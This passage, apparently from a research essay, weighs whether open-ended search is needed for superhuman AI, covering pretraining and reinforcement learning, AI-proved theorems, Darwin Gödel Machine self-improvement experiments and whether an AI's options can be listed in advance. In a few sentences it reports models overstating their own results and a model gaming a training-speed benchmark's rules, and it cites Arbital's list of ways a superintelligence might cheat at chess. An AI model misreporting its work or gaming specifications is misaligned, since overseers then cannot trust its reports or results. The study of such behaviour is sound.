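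*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz mentions three reasons for caution. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, the test set is small, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during this period. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a similar chart for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, and the loss also falls over time in that chart.

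So pretraining did not reach a lasting plateau. Whether this refutes the prediction depends on the words "by scaling alone". The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent growth in models' capabilities to better algorithms, although he still considers computing power an important foundation for AI research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, a total that Anthropic later clarified includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). If developers improved their methods and data while they scaled up, nobody has tested what scaling alone would have done.

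The prediction was wrong as most readers would have understood it, because pretraining still produces gains two years later. It is hard to judge if read literally, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of the new pretraining data is still passive, because developers can also have models write or select it.

### How much do leading models owe to reinforcement learning?

No leading model of 2025 or 2026 is a clean test of learning from fixed data, because developers train these models in at least two stages. Kaplan describes pretraining as teaching a model to compress the information in text, and reinforcement learning as then teaching it tasks such as solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model tries a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the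 successful kinds of attempt more likely.

Researchers disagree about which stage matters more. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) thinks that the other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Raschka similarly holds that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it use that knowledge, and the software around it lets it apply the knowledge to a task. If they are right, most of a model's ability comes from learning from collected data, and reinforcement learning brings out abilities that are already partly there.

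But two outside analyses give the later stages a larger role:

- nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of posts that continued into 2026, finds that the best models' scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. OpenAI had just introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount about a year later.
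- Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), studied models that anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores on a broad index of abilities still rose about half as fast as they did for the best such models overall. He is unsure whether the same is true of the leading companies' private models.

Pretraining and reinforcement learning evidently both matter. Pretraining alone has not produced the systems people now use, and reinforcement learning starts from a model that has already learned a great deal from human writing.

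Reinforcement learning is not necessarily open-ended, either. A company could write 100,000 mathematics problems and train a model on them until it stopped improving. Jiang and colleagues would call this a static environment, and it is close to training on fixed data. The company could instead have a program keep inventing problems that the model can only just solve, as ACCEL does with obstacle courses. That would look much more open-ended. OpenAI and Anthropic have said little in public about how far they use either method, so their statements show that reinforcement learning is important, but not that open-endedness is.

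### The mathematics of late 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems in mathematics and related fields. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns problems such as dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division is extremely hard for large networks, but fast methods can always get reasonably close. The conjecture implies that, for many such problems, getting even slightly closer than these methods do is as hard as solving a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

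The proof has been verified in Lean. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for many years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built up recursively, which was not either of the two that researchers in her field would have expected. She found the paper almost impossible to read without help from an AI model, but thought there was a lot to learn from it.

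This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a system that starts from human text can only rearrange human concepts. The proof also resembles what Hughes and colleagues say an open-ended system should produce, because it surprised an expert who expected to learn from it. But one proof can't show that the surprises would continue.

Other results soon followed. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of the same conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day in November. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a grid of numbers. Their definitions are very similar, but one is easy to calculate and the other requires vastly more additions and multiplications. The two proofs gave different estimates of how many more, so neither company had simply copied the other's result. *The stochastic parrots have apparently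 proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that three days earlier, Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with a formal proof of 17.4 million lines.

These results show that models which begin by learning from human writing can make discoveries. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues described foundation models as limited in their ability to discover new knowledge. That was fair at the time, but it doesn't describe these systems well.

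We can learn less from the results about how the systems became able to do this. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, collected what was public about the October release. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 major open problems, so it did not have to find its own. On average, each of the 372 results took about as much computing as three hours of OpenAI's most expensive chatbot subscription, which they estimate cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

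The low cost suggests that the model, once trained, could find a major proof without a vast search by thousands of cooperating agents. Like the frozen theorem prover that never chooses a problem, the model supplied proofs for questions that people gave it. But we can't infer from the cost of using a model how its makers trained it.

If OpenAI trained the model on a fixed collection of text and a fixed list of problems, an ordinary training process can produce a system that solves math problems no person could. This would be strong evidence against the construction claim for mathematics, and some evidence against it in general. If the model instead learned from an endless supply of problems that got harder as it improved, the results would fit the construction claim well but wouldn't prove it, since a fixed list might have worked just as well. Testing this would require training the same pretrained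 model both ways, with the same amount of computing power, and comparing the results.

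## Do AI systems improve further when their search is open-ended?

To test whether open-ended search improves AI systems further, researchers have run the same coding agents with and without it. A coding agent combines a language model with software that lets it read, write and run code. These experiments are less ambitious than training a model in two different ways, because the agents rewrite only the software around the language model, such as their tools and instructions.

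"Open-ended" here means that the system keeps an archive of earlier agents and sometimes builds on one that isn't the best so far. This is looser than Hughes and colleagues' definition. The researchers compared the agents' test scores, which don't show whether the agents stayed novel and learnable to an observer, as that definition requires.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would help. For most changes to real software, nobody can produce such a proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Clune is one of the paper's senior authors.

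Their system starts with one simple agent and repeats four steps until it has made 80 new ones:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favoring agents that score well and have few children.
2. A second language model reads the records of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make the improvement, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts a set of coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

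The chance that the system picks a given agent in the first step is proportional to:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solves, and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine children gets a weight of 0.050. An agent that solves only 20% and has no children gets 0.047, so the system is almost as likely to pick it.

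SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix problems in real software projects. The first agent solved 20% of the tasks, and the best later one solved 50%. On a 50-task sample from Polyglot, a test that uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%. On the full test it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, so the sample overstated the gain.

The agents made the kind of improvements a human engineer might make. For example, the first agent could only view or replace a whole file, but a later one could edit single lines. Another change let an agent attempt a task several times and choose the best attempt. Some of these improvements also helped other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. But when Zhang and colleagues swapped models in the same way on Polyglot, the gain was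 only about one percentage point.

They also ran the search with parts of it removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every change (no self-improvement) | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the newest working agent (no open-ended exploration) | 23.0% | 14.0% |

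The last row is weaker evidence for open-endedness than it looks, because the system without its archive is a weak comparison. That version barely improved, but it keeps building on the newest agent even when the latest change has made things worse, whereas most programmers would go back to the last good version.

The version that always builds on the best agent is a fairer comparison. It closes nearly two-thirds of the gap between the bottom row and the full system. Building on weaker agents as well adds about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. The gain is useful, but the 8 points on Polyglot are only four tasks out of 50. Three repeat runs of the full system averaged 40.7% on Polyglot, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its score is fairly stable. Zhang and colleagues list only one score for each of the other versions, so it is hard to know how much of the difference is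 luck.

The history of the best SWE-bench agent suggests why weaker agents can be worth keeping. Two of its ancestors scored worse than their own parents, so a search that built only on the best agent would probably have passed them over. They were what Stanley and Lehman call stepping stones. Such agents are hard to recognize before their descendants exist. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that tries to identify them by evaluating each agent's whole line of descendants.

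### Beyond coding

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself, because rewriting an agent is a coding task. Most self-improving systems would lack this advantage. For example, getting better at writing poetry would not make an agent better at rewriting itself.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this limitation. People had written the original system's procedure for proposing improvements, and the agents couldn't change it. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that proposes improvements, and it can rewrite both. On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the original system had, although nobody had designed them for coding.

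Zhang and colleagues then tested them on two other tasks. One was to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted or rejected a paper. The other was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. They ran each version five times. The table gives the median scores, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses:

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
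| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| No self-improvement | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No open-ended exploration | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |

The paper-review scores make the improvement look larger than it is. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and random guessing would get about half of these decisions right, so much of the rise to 0.710 may come from learning to use the correct format. The wide interval in the last row also means that at least one of the five runs without an archive scored 0.56 or more. The archive evidently made runs much more likely to recover from their bad start, but it is less clear how much the archive improved the agents that did recover. In the version without open-ended exploration, each new agent again replaces the last one, whether or not it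 is better.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their hyperagents had become better at improving. They took agents that had practiced on paper review and robot rewards and had them build graders for mathematical olympiad solutions. After 50 attempts, the best grader scored 0.630, while graders built with the first agent's procedure still scored 0.0. Nearly all the benefit came from the part of the program that proposes improvements. In the earlier runs, the agents had given themselves a memory for past results and a way to track which changes worked.

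This is good evidence that a system can learn a general skill of improving agents, though the skill may provide only a head start. When Zhang and colleagues ran the full system for 200 attempts, hyperagents with earlier practice reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. They say they haven't shown unlimited or accelerating improvement. The tasks, the scoring and the language models stayed the same throughout.

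### Combining what different branches find

Much of an archive can also go to waste. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent inherits only from its own ancestors, so a useful tool from one branch never reaches the others. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) gave each parent in a pair access to the other's code changes and test records before the pair produced two children.

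They compared this with a search modeled on the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both searches produced the same number of agents, 60 for SWE-bench and 40 for Polyglot:

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Shared experience | 71.0% | 88.3% |
| Separate branches | 56.7% | 68.3% |

Weng and colleagues identified nine important tools that agents had developed. The best agent with shared experience had eight of them, and the best agent from the separate branches had five. The search with separate branches had also produced the other four, but on branches that didn't lead to its best agent.

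Comparing the two systems suggests that variety helps more when a system can combine what it finds. This isn't certain, because Weng and colleagues also changed the rule for choosing parents, to favor agents that solve different tasks from the others. The comparison doesn't test whether open-ended search is better than an alternative, because both systems keep an archive and build on a variety of agents. Both searches switched to a stronger language model partway through, so rewritten code doesn't account for all of the rise from 20% to 71% on SWE-bench.

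AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies a related kind of search to mathematics and engineering. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to alter some of the better ones, and scores the results with a test that the user normally supplies. It is also designed to avoid accumulating near-copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the search balances programs' scores against features such as length and complexity, so that different kinds of program survive.

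AlphaEvolve has produced useful results, including faster matrix multiplication and better scheduling in Google's data centers. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call it the clearest case so far of AI output feeding back into AI development in their survey of 1,250 papers, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. But these results don't show how much variety in the search contributed. A more relevant result in the survey comes from LEVI, another evolutionary system, whose developers found that a better search could make up for a smaller language model. LEVI keeps a varied archive, but it also chooses more carefully which model to use and which tests to run, so the archive may explain only part of the result.

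### Can AI systems do AI research?

To improve itself by open-ended search, an AI has to be good at research as well as at fixing its own tools. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested this by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but still did not fully solve the task.

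Jaffe and Sherburn got a more favorable result the same month with *TasteVal*, eight research problems in areas such as choosing training data and resisting adversarial prompts. The model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempts, so it could match their results with less than half as much. 24 experts made the human attempts, at least two on each problem. According to Clark (2026), in *Creativity and RSI; worse-than-China open weight models; AI goes to space*, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be slight or very large. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

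These results are compatible because the tasks were different. Both gave the model a problem, but *TasteVal* measured how well it chose experiments, while Epoch AI's task required a new method that worked about as well as the best human idea. The models also differed, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the tasks. Neither test compared open-ended search with anything else. Together they suggest that AI can already run a line of research efficiently, but that in at least one case it fell far short of a human invention. The proofs of late 2026 show that models can invent methods in mathematics, where a computer can check every step.

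### "Only as real as its verification"

Chen and colleagues found this difference throughout the papers they surveyed. They conclude that self-improvement is "only as real as its verification", meaning that a system can only improve as far as something can reliably tell better from worse. They rank the available checks from strongest to weakest:

- A formal checker, such as a program that checks proofs, accepts only correct work.
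- Running the code gives reliable feedback, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong.
- A second AI model can judge almost anything, but it makes mistakes, and a system can learn to exploit them.
- A model's confidence in its own answer is the cheapest check and the easiest to fool.

The systems with the most impressive improvements mostly use the first two. AlphaEvolve can score a program by running it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each agent on coding tasks. Chen and colleagues say they noticed this pattern but did not measure it. Most of the papers were months old, and one person sorted them into categories, so we should treat the pattern as a well-informed generalization.

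In one experiment in the survey, researchers had models criticize and revise their own work for ten rounds with no outside check. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, as the models increasingly reworded what they already had. Adding a single outside check in the third round was enough for the revisions to start adding new information again.

Even a fairly strong check can fail once a system tries hard enough to satisfy it. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, researchers asked models to shorten the training time of a small image-recognition network that had to reach 94% accuracy. Claude Fable 5 beat the record but also found ways to meet the written rules without doing what the researchers wanted. Sometimes a system can notice that a measure has stopped working. Chen and colleagues describe an AI system that ran the later stages of another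 model's training for several weeks. It noticed that its internal score kept rising while an outside score did not, and stopped relying on the internal one. It could only do this because it had the outside score for comparison.

### Choosing what to work on

An open-ended system also has to decide what is worth trying. Suppose an AI is looking for new medicines. A laboratory test can show within days whether a molecule binds to a certain protein, but researchers may not know whether that protein was the right target until a clinical trial ends years later. Even a successful trial doesn't show whether the same money would have done more good on a different disease, because nobody ran the alternative project.

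Chen and colleagues divide this problem into two parts. The first is judging a proposal that somebody has already made. Researchers can test this, for example by comparing a model's opinion with those of expert reviewers. In one such test of 1,099 research proposals, all twelve leading models were too optimistic. The second part is thinking of the right question, or noticing that a question is no longer worth asking. Checking answers better doesn't help with this, because a system can score very well on a problem that no longer matters.

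AI companies report some progress here. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in its research. But in the same account, Claude handles incremental work between major changes of approach. A research group makes many small decisions for every large one, so people could make 5% of the decisions and still make all the most important ones.

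This difficulty particularly affects open-ended search. The Darwin Gödel Machine can rely on a strong check because its goal never changes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version should also invent its own tasks, as a truly open-ended process would. That version would need a way to tell worthwhile tasks from pointless ones. The obvious candidate is another model's judgment, which is a much weaker check.

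Some training methods already have a model invent its own problems. In one approach, a "challenger" writes problems that a "solver" can barely solve, and both improve together. Chen and colleagues report that this works very well when a program can check the answers. But challengers tend to settle on a narrow range of problems that reliably earn reward, which leaves the solver little new to learn. AdA's progress likewise leveled off once it had learned most of what it could from its tasks.

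### What the comparisons can support

The experiments suggest that when a coding agent rewrites its own software about a hundred times or fewer, keeping an archive of varied agents helps it find better versions. It probably does somewhat better if it doesn't always build on the best one. The full Darwin Gödel Machine improved more than the alternatives in the same number of attempts, which is modest evidence that open-endedness is the fastest route.

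It is much weaker evidence for the construction claim. Zhang and colleagues call open-ended exploration "necessary for sustained improvement", but they mean that their own system mostly got stuck without it. Removing a part from one design isn't enough to show that every design needs it. A gasoline car won't run without spark plugs, for example, but diesel and electric cars don't have any.

Using a better language model can also produce a high score on SWE-bench. The best agent from the original Darwin Gödel Machine solved 50% of the tasks it attempted. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% by 2026. This doesn't refute the construction claim, since Anthropic may have used open-ended methods to train the model. But it does mean that a large gap between two versions of an agent in 2025 is weak evidence about which method would work better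 with the models of 2026, let alone with superhuman ones. A stronger model might need fewer detours because it makes fewer bad changes, or it might gain more from an archive because it can combine more of what it finds.

### A better experiment

To test the construction claim, researchers would have to train the model itself. They could start with three copies of the same pretrained model and give each the same amount of computing power:

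- The first copy trains on a large, fixed list of problems that experts have written as well as they can.
- The second trains on problems that a program keeps inventing in response to what the model can do.
- The third trains on a recording of the second copy's problems, in the same order.

The second copy might do better because it gets better problems or because the problems adapt to it. Comparing it with the third copy helps distinguish these explanations. If the third copy does just as well, adaptation during training isn't needed once the right problems exist. An open-ended process would still have produced those problems, but developers could then use them as an ordinary dataset.

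Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with different amounts of computing power. Here are some invented scores on a test where the best human experts get 75:

| Training | 1 unit of computing | 10 units | 100 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented problems | 40 | 55 | 70 | 85 |
| Fixed list, if open-endedness is only faster | 30 | 45 | 60 | 77 |
| Fixed list, if open-endedness is necessary | 30 | 37 | 40 | 41 |

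With one unit of computing, the two possibilities for the fixed list look identical. The agent experiments are like the first column because they compare systems at a single, fairly small budget. Only the larger budgets show whether the fixed list slows improvement or stops it. Even then, a curve that looks flat might rise again with a better training method, so researchers would need to put as much effort into improving the first copy's training as the second's.

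A test containing only problems like those on the fixed list could miss what open-ended training is supposed to add. Outside experts could write new problems after training ends, including some like Epoch AI's, where the task is to find a method that people invented only after the model's training data cutoff. The researchers should also check that the second copy's training is open-ended by measuring how well observers can predict its later problems and solutions.

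A small version of this experiment looks feasible. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 experiments with 18 leading models. Some of the experiments ran for eight days on eight advanced chips. They measured how well AI agents could speed up the training of a small language model, which is a different question, but the same scale would be enough to repeat each kind of training several times on small models. Reaching superhuman ability would require far more computing power, and results from small models might not carry over.

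If the copy with the fixed list became superhuman across a wide range of tasks, the construction claim would be false, at least as a claim about the algorithm that trains the AI. If the copy stayed below human level, the claim could still be false, because someone could write a better list. Repeated failures by skilled teams with large budgets would make the claim more believable but could not prove it.

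## Does open-endedness mean that a system's options cannot be listed?

Better experiments could eventually show how developers have to build a superhuman AI, but they would not show whether anyone could say beforehand what it might do. If a system keeps producing new things, whether a list of what it will produce must be incomplete depends on what goes on the list and who writes it.

### Four things to list

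A list of everything a system can do could contain its primitive actions, its strategies, the outcomes it could bring about, or only the kinds of outcome. The table compares these for a Go program and an AI assistant that acts through an ordinary keyboard.

| What goes on the list | Go program | Assistant with a keyboard |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive actions | Place a stone on one of 361 points, or pass | Press one of about 100 keys |
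| Strategies | Every plan that gives a move for each position | Every plan that gives a key for each situation |
| Outcomes | Every possible final board | Every possible effect on files, bank accounts and people |
| Kinds of outcome | Black wins, White wins | Someone loses money, a secret gets out, and so on |

A complete list of the moves in Go has 362 entries, but a list of strategies would be far longer, because a strategy has to give a move for every position the program might face. With 362 choices in each position, there are 362², or 131,044, strategies for two positions and about 4 × 10²⁵ for ten. Each point on a full board can be empty, black or white, which makes about 10¹⁷² arrangements. The rules exclude most of these, but too many remain for anyone to write out even one strategy position by position, let alone every strategy.

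Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended because of its strategies. But anyone could have listed its primitive actions before it was built, and even its most famous move was on one of the board's 361 points. So a system can be open-ended and still have a short, complete list of moves.

A list of legal moves doesn't help AlphaGo's opponent, who already knows where stones can be placed. Similarly, an AI assistant can use the same hundred keys on a keyboard to write a poem or empty a bank account, so listing the keys doesn't help anyone predict which it will do. A list of strategies or outcomes would be more useful, but it is much too long to write.

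The author of a list of kinds of outcome decides how broad each kind is. A list written in 1990 could have included theft, but not the theft of bitcoins, because bitcoins did not exist yet. A list containing only "harmful" and "harmless" would cover every possible outcome, but nobody could use it to decide which precautions to take. A useful advance list therefore needs kinds that are narrow enough to act on, and the narrower they are, the more likely it is that some outcome will fall outside them.

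### A machine that prints everything

A system's output can even be perfectly known yet useless as an advance list of its options. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2018) begins with a weak definition of open-endedness, under which a system is open-ended if, whatever state it has reached, it will later reach a more complex one. One way to measure a state's complexity is by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

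A trivial machine meets this definition by printing every string of 0s and 1s in order: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. Short programs can produce only a limited number of strings, so a machine that never repeats itself must eventually print strings that require longer programs.

Anyone can say in advance exactly what this machine will print. Since 0s and 1s can encode any text, picture or program, the output will include the design of every possible weapon and a proof of every provable theorem, along with vastly more nonsense. Knowing this doesn't help anyone decide what to guard against, because finding the dangerous strings would require already knowing what makes a string dangerous.

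The reader would also run out of time. At a billion strings a second, the machine would need about 40 trillion years to get through the strings with fewer than 100 binary digits. A string of 100 binary digits holds only about twelve letters of ordinary text.

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues don't think such a machine resembles life, so they propose a stronger definition under which a system's complexity must not drop significantly as it runs. The printing machine seems to fail this test, because it keeps returning to simple strings such as a long row of zeros. It will also eventually print the right response to any environment. Producing the right response once is therefore not enough for their definition of adaptation, which requires a system to stay adapted once it has become so.

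The definition from Hughes and colleagues excludes both the machine and a program that only counts upward. But a system whose output can be listed could still count as open-ended under that definition.

### A coin and the weather

In an invented example, a machine keeps tossing a coin whose bias toward heads grows. Toss T comes up heads with probability 1 − 1/(T + 2), so the chance of heads is 90% on toss 8 and 99% on toss 98.

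The observer starts out convinced that heads are rare and changes her mind very slowly. After seeing t tosses, she gives heads a probability of q = 1/2 − 1/(t + 2) on every later toss. That is about 17% after one toss and 40% after eight, and it never reaches 50%. Her loss is the squared difference between her forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. On average it is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² + p(1 − 2q)

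For example, after one toss her expected loss on toss 8 is 0.028 + 0.9 × 0.667, or 0.628. The table gives some others:

| Tosses seen so far | Loss on toss 8 | Loss on toss 98 | Loss on toss 998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.628 | 0.688 | 0.694 |
| 8 | | 0.358 | 0.360 |
| 98 | | | 0.260 |

The losses increase along each row because she always expects tails, and later tosses are more likely to be heads. They decrease down each column because her forecast moves toward the truth. Both patterns continue forever, so the coin is novel and learnable to her, and therefore open-ended, even though the only artifacts it can produce are heads and tails.

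An observer who learned faster would disagree. Suppose she gives heads a probability of 90% after a few tosses. Her expected loss is then 0.09 on toss 8 and 0.018 on toss 98. Later tosses are easier for her to predict, so the coin fails the novelty condition.

A defender of the definition could reply that the slow observer is a bad one, and Hughes and colleagues do suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree about which systems are open-ended. But other examples don't depend on a slow learner. Suppose every day in a town is either wet or dry, and each day has a 90% chance of being like the day before. The forecaster knows this rule exactly. Her expected loss is 0.09 for tomorrow's weather, 0.148 for the day after and 0.184 for the day after that. For later days it keeps rising toward 0.25 without reaching it.

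The weather meets the novelty condition because more distant days are always harder to predict, and it meets the learnability condition because any given day gets easier to predict as it comes closer. No forecaster could do better, because everything she doesn't know is due to chance. Hughes and colleagues probably didn't intend to count the weather as open-ended, since they wanted to exclude systems that are merely random. Their definition excludes randomness that is equally hard to predict however far ahead one looks, such as the dots on a noisy television, but not randomness that builds up over time.

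In both examples, the observer can easily list the artifacts that could come next but has trouble predicting which one will. The definition's two conditions concern only prediction, so if an open-ended system's options are hard to list, the difficulty must come from something else.

### Rich and narrow domains

The most important addition is a claim about the domain, or setting, in which a system acts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the dangers of superintelligence, distinguishes between rich and narrow domains. According to the entry *rich domain*, a domain is rich relative to human intelligence to the extent that it meets two conditions. First, its space of possible strategies is too large and irregular for people to find all the best ones by searching. Second, people can't easily use what they know about how the domain works to rule out particular events or tell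 which goals are out of reach.

Tic-tac-toe is narrow by both standards. People can work through every line of play, so even a superintelligence can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies, according to *Cognitive uncontainability* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment.

Go is an in-between case because nobody can search all its strategies, but its rules firmly limit what can happen. No sequence of legal moves can put more than 361 stones on the board or take money from the opponent's bank account. A short list of the kinds of outcome in Go is therefore reliable. For an advance list, such limits matter more than the number of strategies.

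Yudkowsky's examples start with tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, considered purely as logic, then move to tic-tac-toe in the real world, the human brain, the internet and finally the real world as a whole. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks above Go because two people playing at a table can do many things that the rules don't mention.

Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* makes the same point with chess. Someone who wants to win a real game could annoy the opponent, offer a bribe of candy, switch the pieces when nobody is looking, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. The article gives about a dozen suggestions to show how many options there are, and even this list ends with a catch-all, which is to achieve the purpose of winning by some entirely different path.

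In a real case described in the *rich domain* entry, an evolutionary search for a clock circuit produced a radio instead. A complete list of the ways to connect the parts would have included that arrangement, but someone who thought of the parts only as switches would not have expected it to receive a signal from outside.

Arbital's article makes a more cautious claim than its title, which suggests that nearly all real tasks are like this. It proposes treating almost every superintelligence as having at least a one-in-three chance of using strategies that people can't foresee. The exception is a system with options as limited as those of a machine that reports only whether a statement is provable in standard set theory. This is advice about how careful to be, and it leaves room for people to narrow a system's options on purpose. But they could be wrong about how narrow the options are, and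 a smarter system could look for a loophole they had missed.

### A weaker observer with limited time

A rich domain makes a system's options hard to list only for an observer who cannot search the domain well enough. Claiming that the options are hard to list therefore also assumes that the observer is weaker than the system and has limited time.

Arbital illustrates the first with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well as it did by making the moves you predicted. So a weaker player can't predict all its moves, though she may still be able to predict that it will win.

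The observer doesn't have to be weaker in every way. Arbital also describes a system that is less capable than people overall but searches a part of the domain that they handle badly. The evolutionary search that found the radio used no knowledge of electronics, but it produced a circuit that an engineer would probably not have considered.

Time matters because many lists are finite but too long to write out in practice. A Go board has a fixed number of points, so someone with unlimited time and paper could list every strategy and work out which is best. That doesn't help people who have to decide next month whether to release a system.

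However, once we assume a rich domain, a weaker observer and limited time, it is unclear what open-endedness adds, because a system's options can be hard to list without it. For example, if developers freeze a computer-hacking AI so that it stops learning, it has a fixed set of tricks. Observers who watch it for long enough stop being surprised, and it is then no longer open-ended to them. But nobody could have listed those tricks before it first ran.

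Open-endedness can make the difficulty last, because the list has to be kept up to date as well as written. The frozen hacker's observers could add each new trick to their list until it was complete. If the hacker kept inventing tricks, they would have to keep adding to the list for as long as the hacker ran, and some new tricks would succeed before anyone had listed them, which matters a great deal in practice.

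### New entries and new headings

How badly a list goes out of date depends on the kind of novelty that appears. *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016), the source of the stricter standard of open-endedness that Stepney prefers, describes three kinds. If an advance list is a set of headings with entries under them, variation changes the details of an entry, as when the price of an existing product goes up. Innovation adds an entry, such as a new product. Emergence, which Stepney calls transformation, adds a heading, as when people first pooled their money to form a company. Someone who had listed the risks of lending to individuals could add another type of borrower fairly easily. Adding the first company would have required more thought, because a company can go bankrupt while its owners keep their houses.

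Banzhaf and colleagues give the example of a car, which isn't open-ended by their standard because the number and kinds of its parts stay the same however far it drives. Open-endedness in this sense does imply that any list made at the start will be incomplete, because the system will eventually produce a type of thing that the list doesn't cover.

This is the best argument that an open-ended system's options cannot be listed, but it is limited because the type of novelty depends on the model the observer starts with. Banzhaf and colleagues point out that a new species is outside the model only if the model didn't already include it. They also write that every kind of novelty can be connected to variations at the lowest level of a system. A biologist who described life only as moving atoms would never need a new type of thing, just as someone who lists keystrokes never needs a new key. An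 observer can therefore always avoid novelty outside the model by describing the system in more basic terms, but the resulting list is about as useful as the output of the machine that prints everything.

Taylor (2019), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, adapts this scheme for people who build artificial worlds. Banzhaf and colleagues update the model as they go, so the first company counts as emergence and the second only as innovation. Taylor instead compares everything with the model from the start of the run. This suits an advance list better, because the list must also be written before the system starts. If it has no heading for companies, it leaves out the hundredth company as well as the first.

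Taylor also counts variation as a form of open-endedness. A fixed space of possibilities can be so large that evolution couldn't visit all the useful points in it within the lifetime of the universe. Such a system is open-ended in practice, even if it isn't in theory. Banzhaf and colleagues had made the same distinction, because they doubted that a finite universe could produce novelty forever. AlphaGo could count as open-ended in Taylor's sense, even though the rules of Go already define every kind of move it can make.

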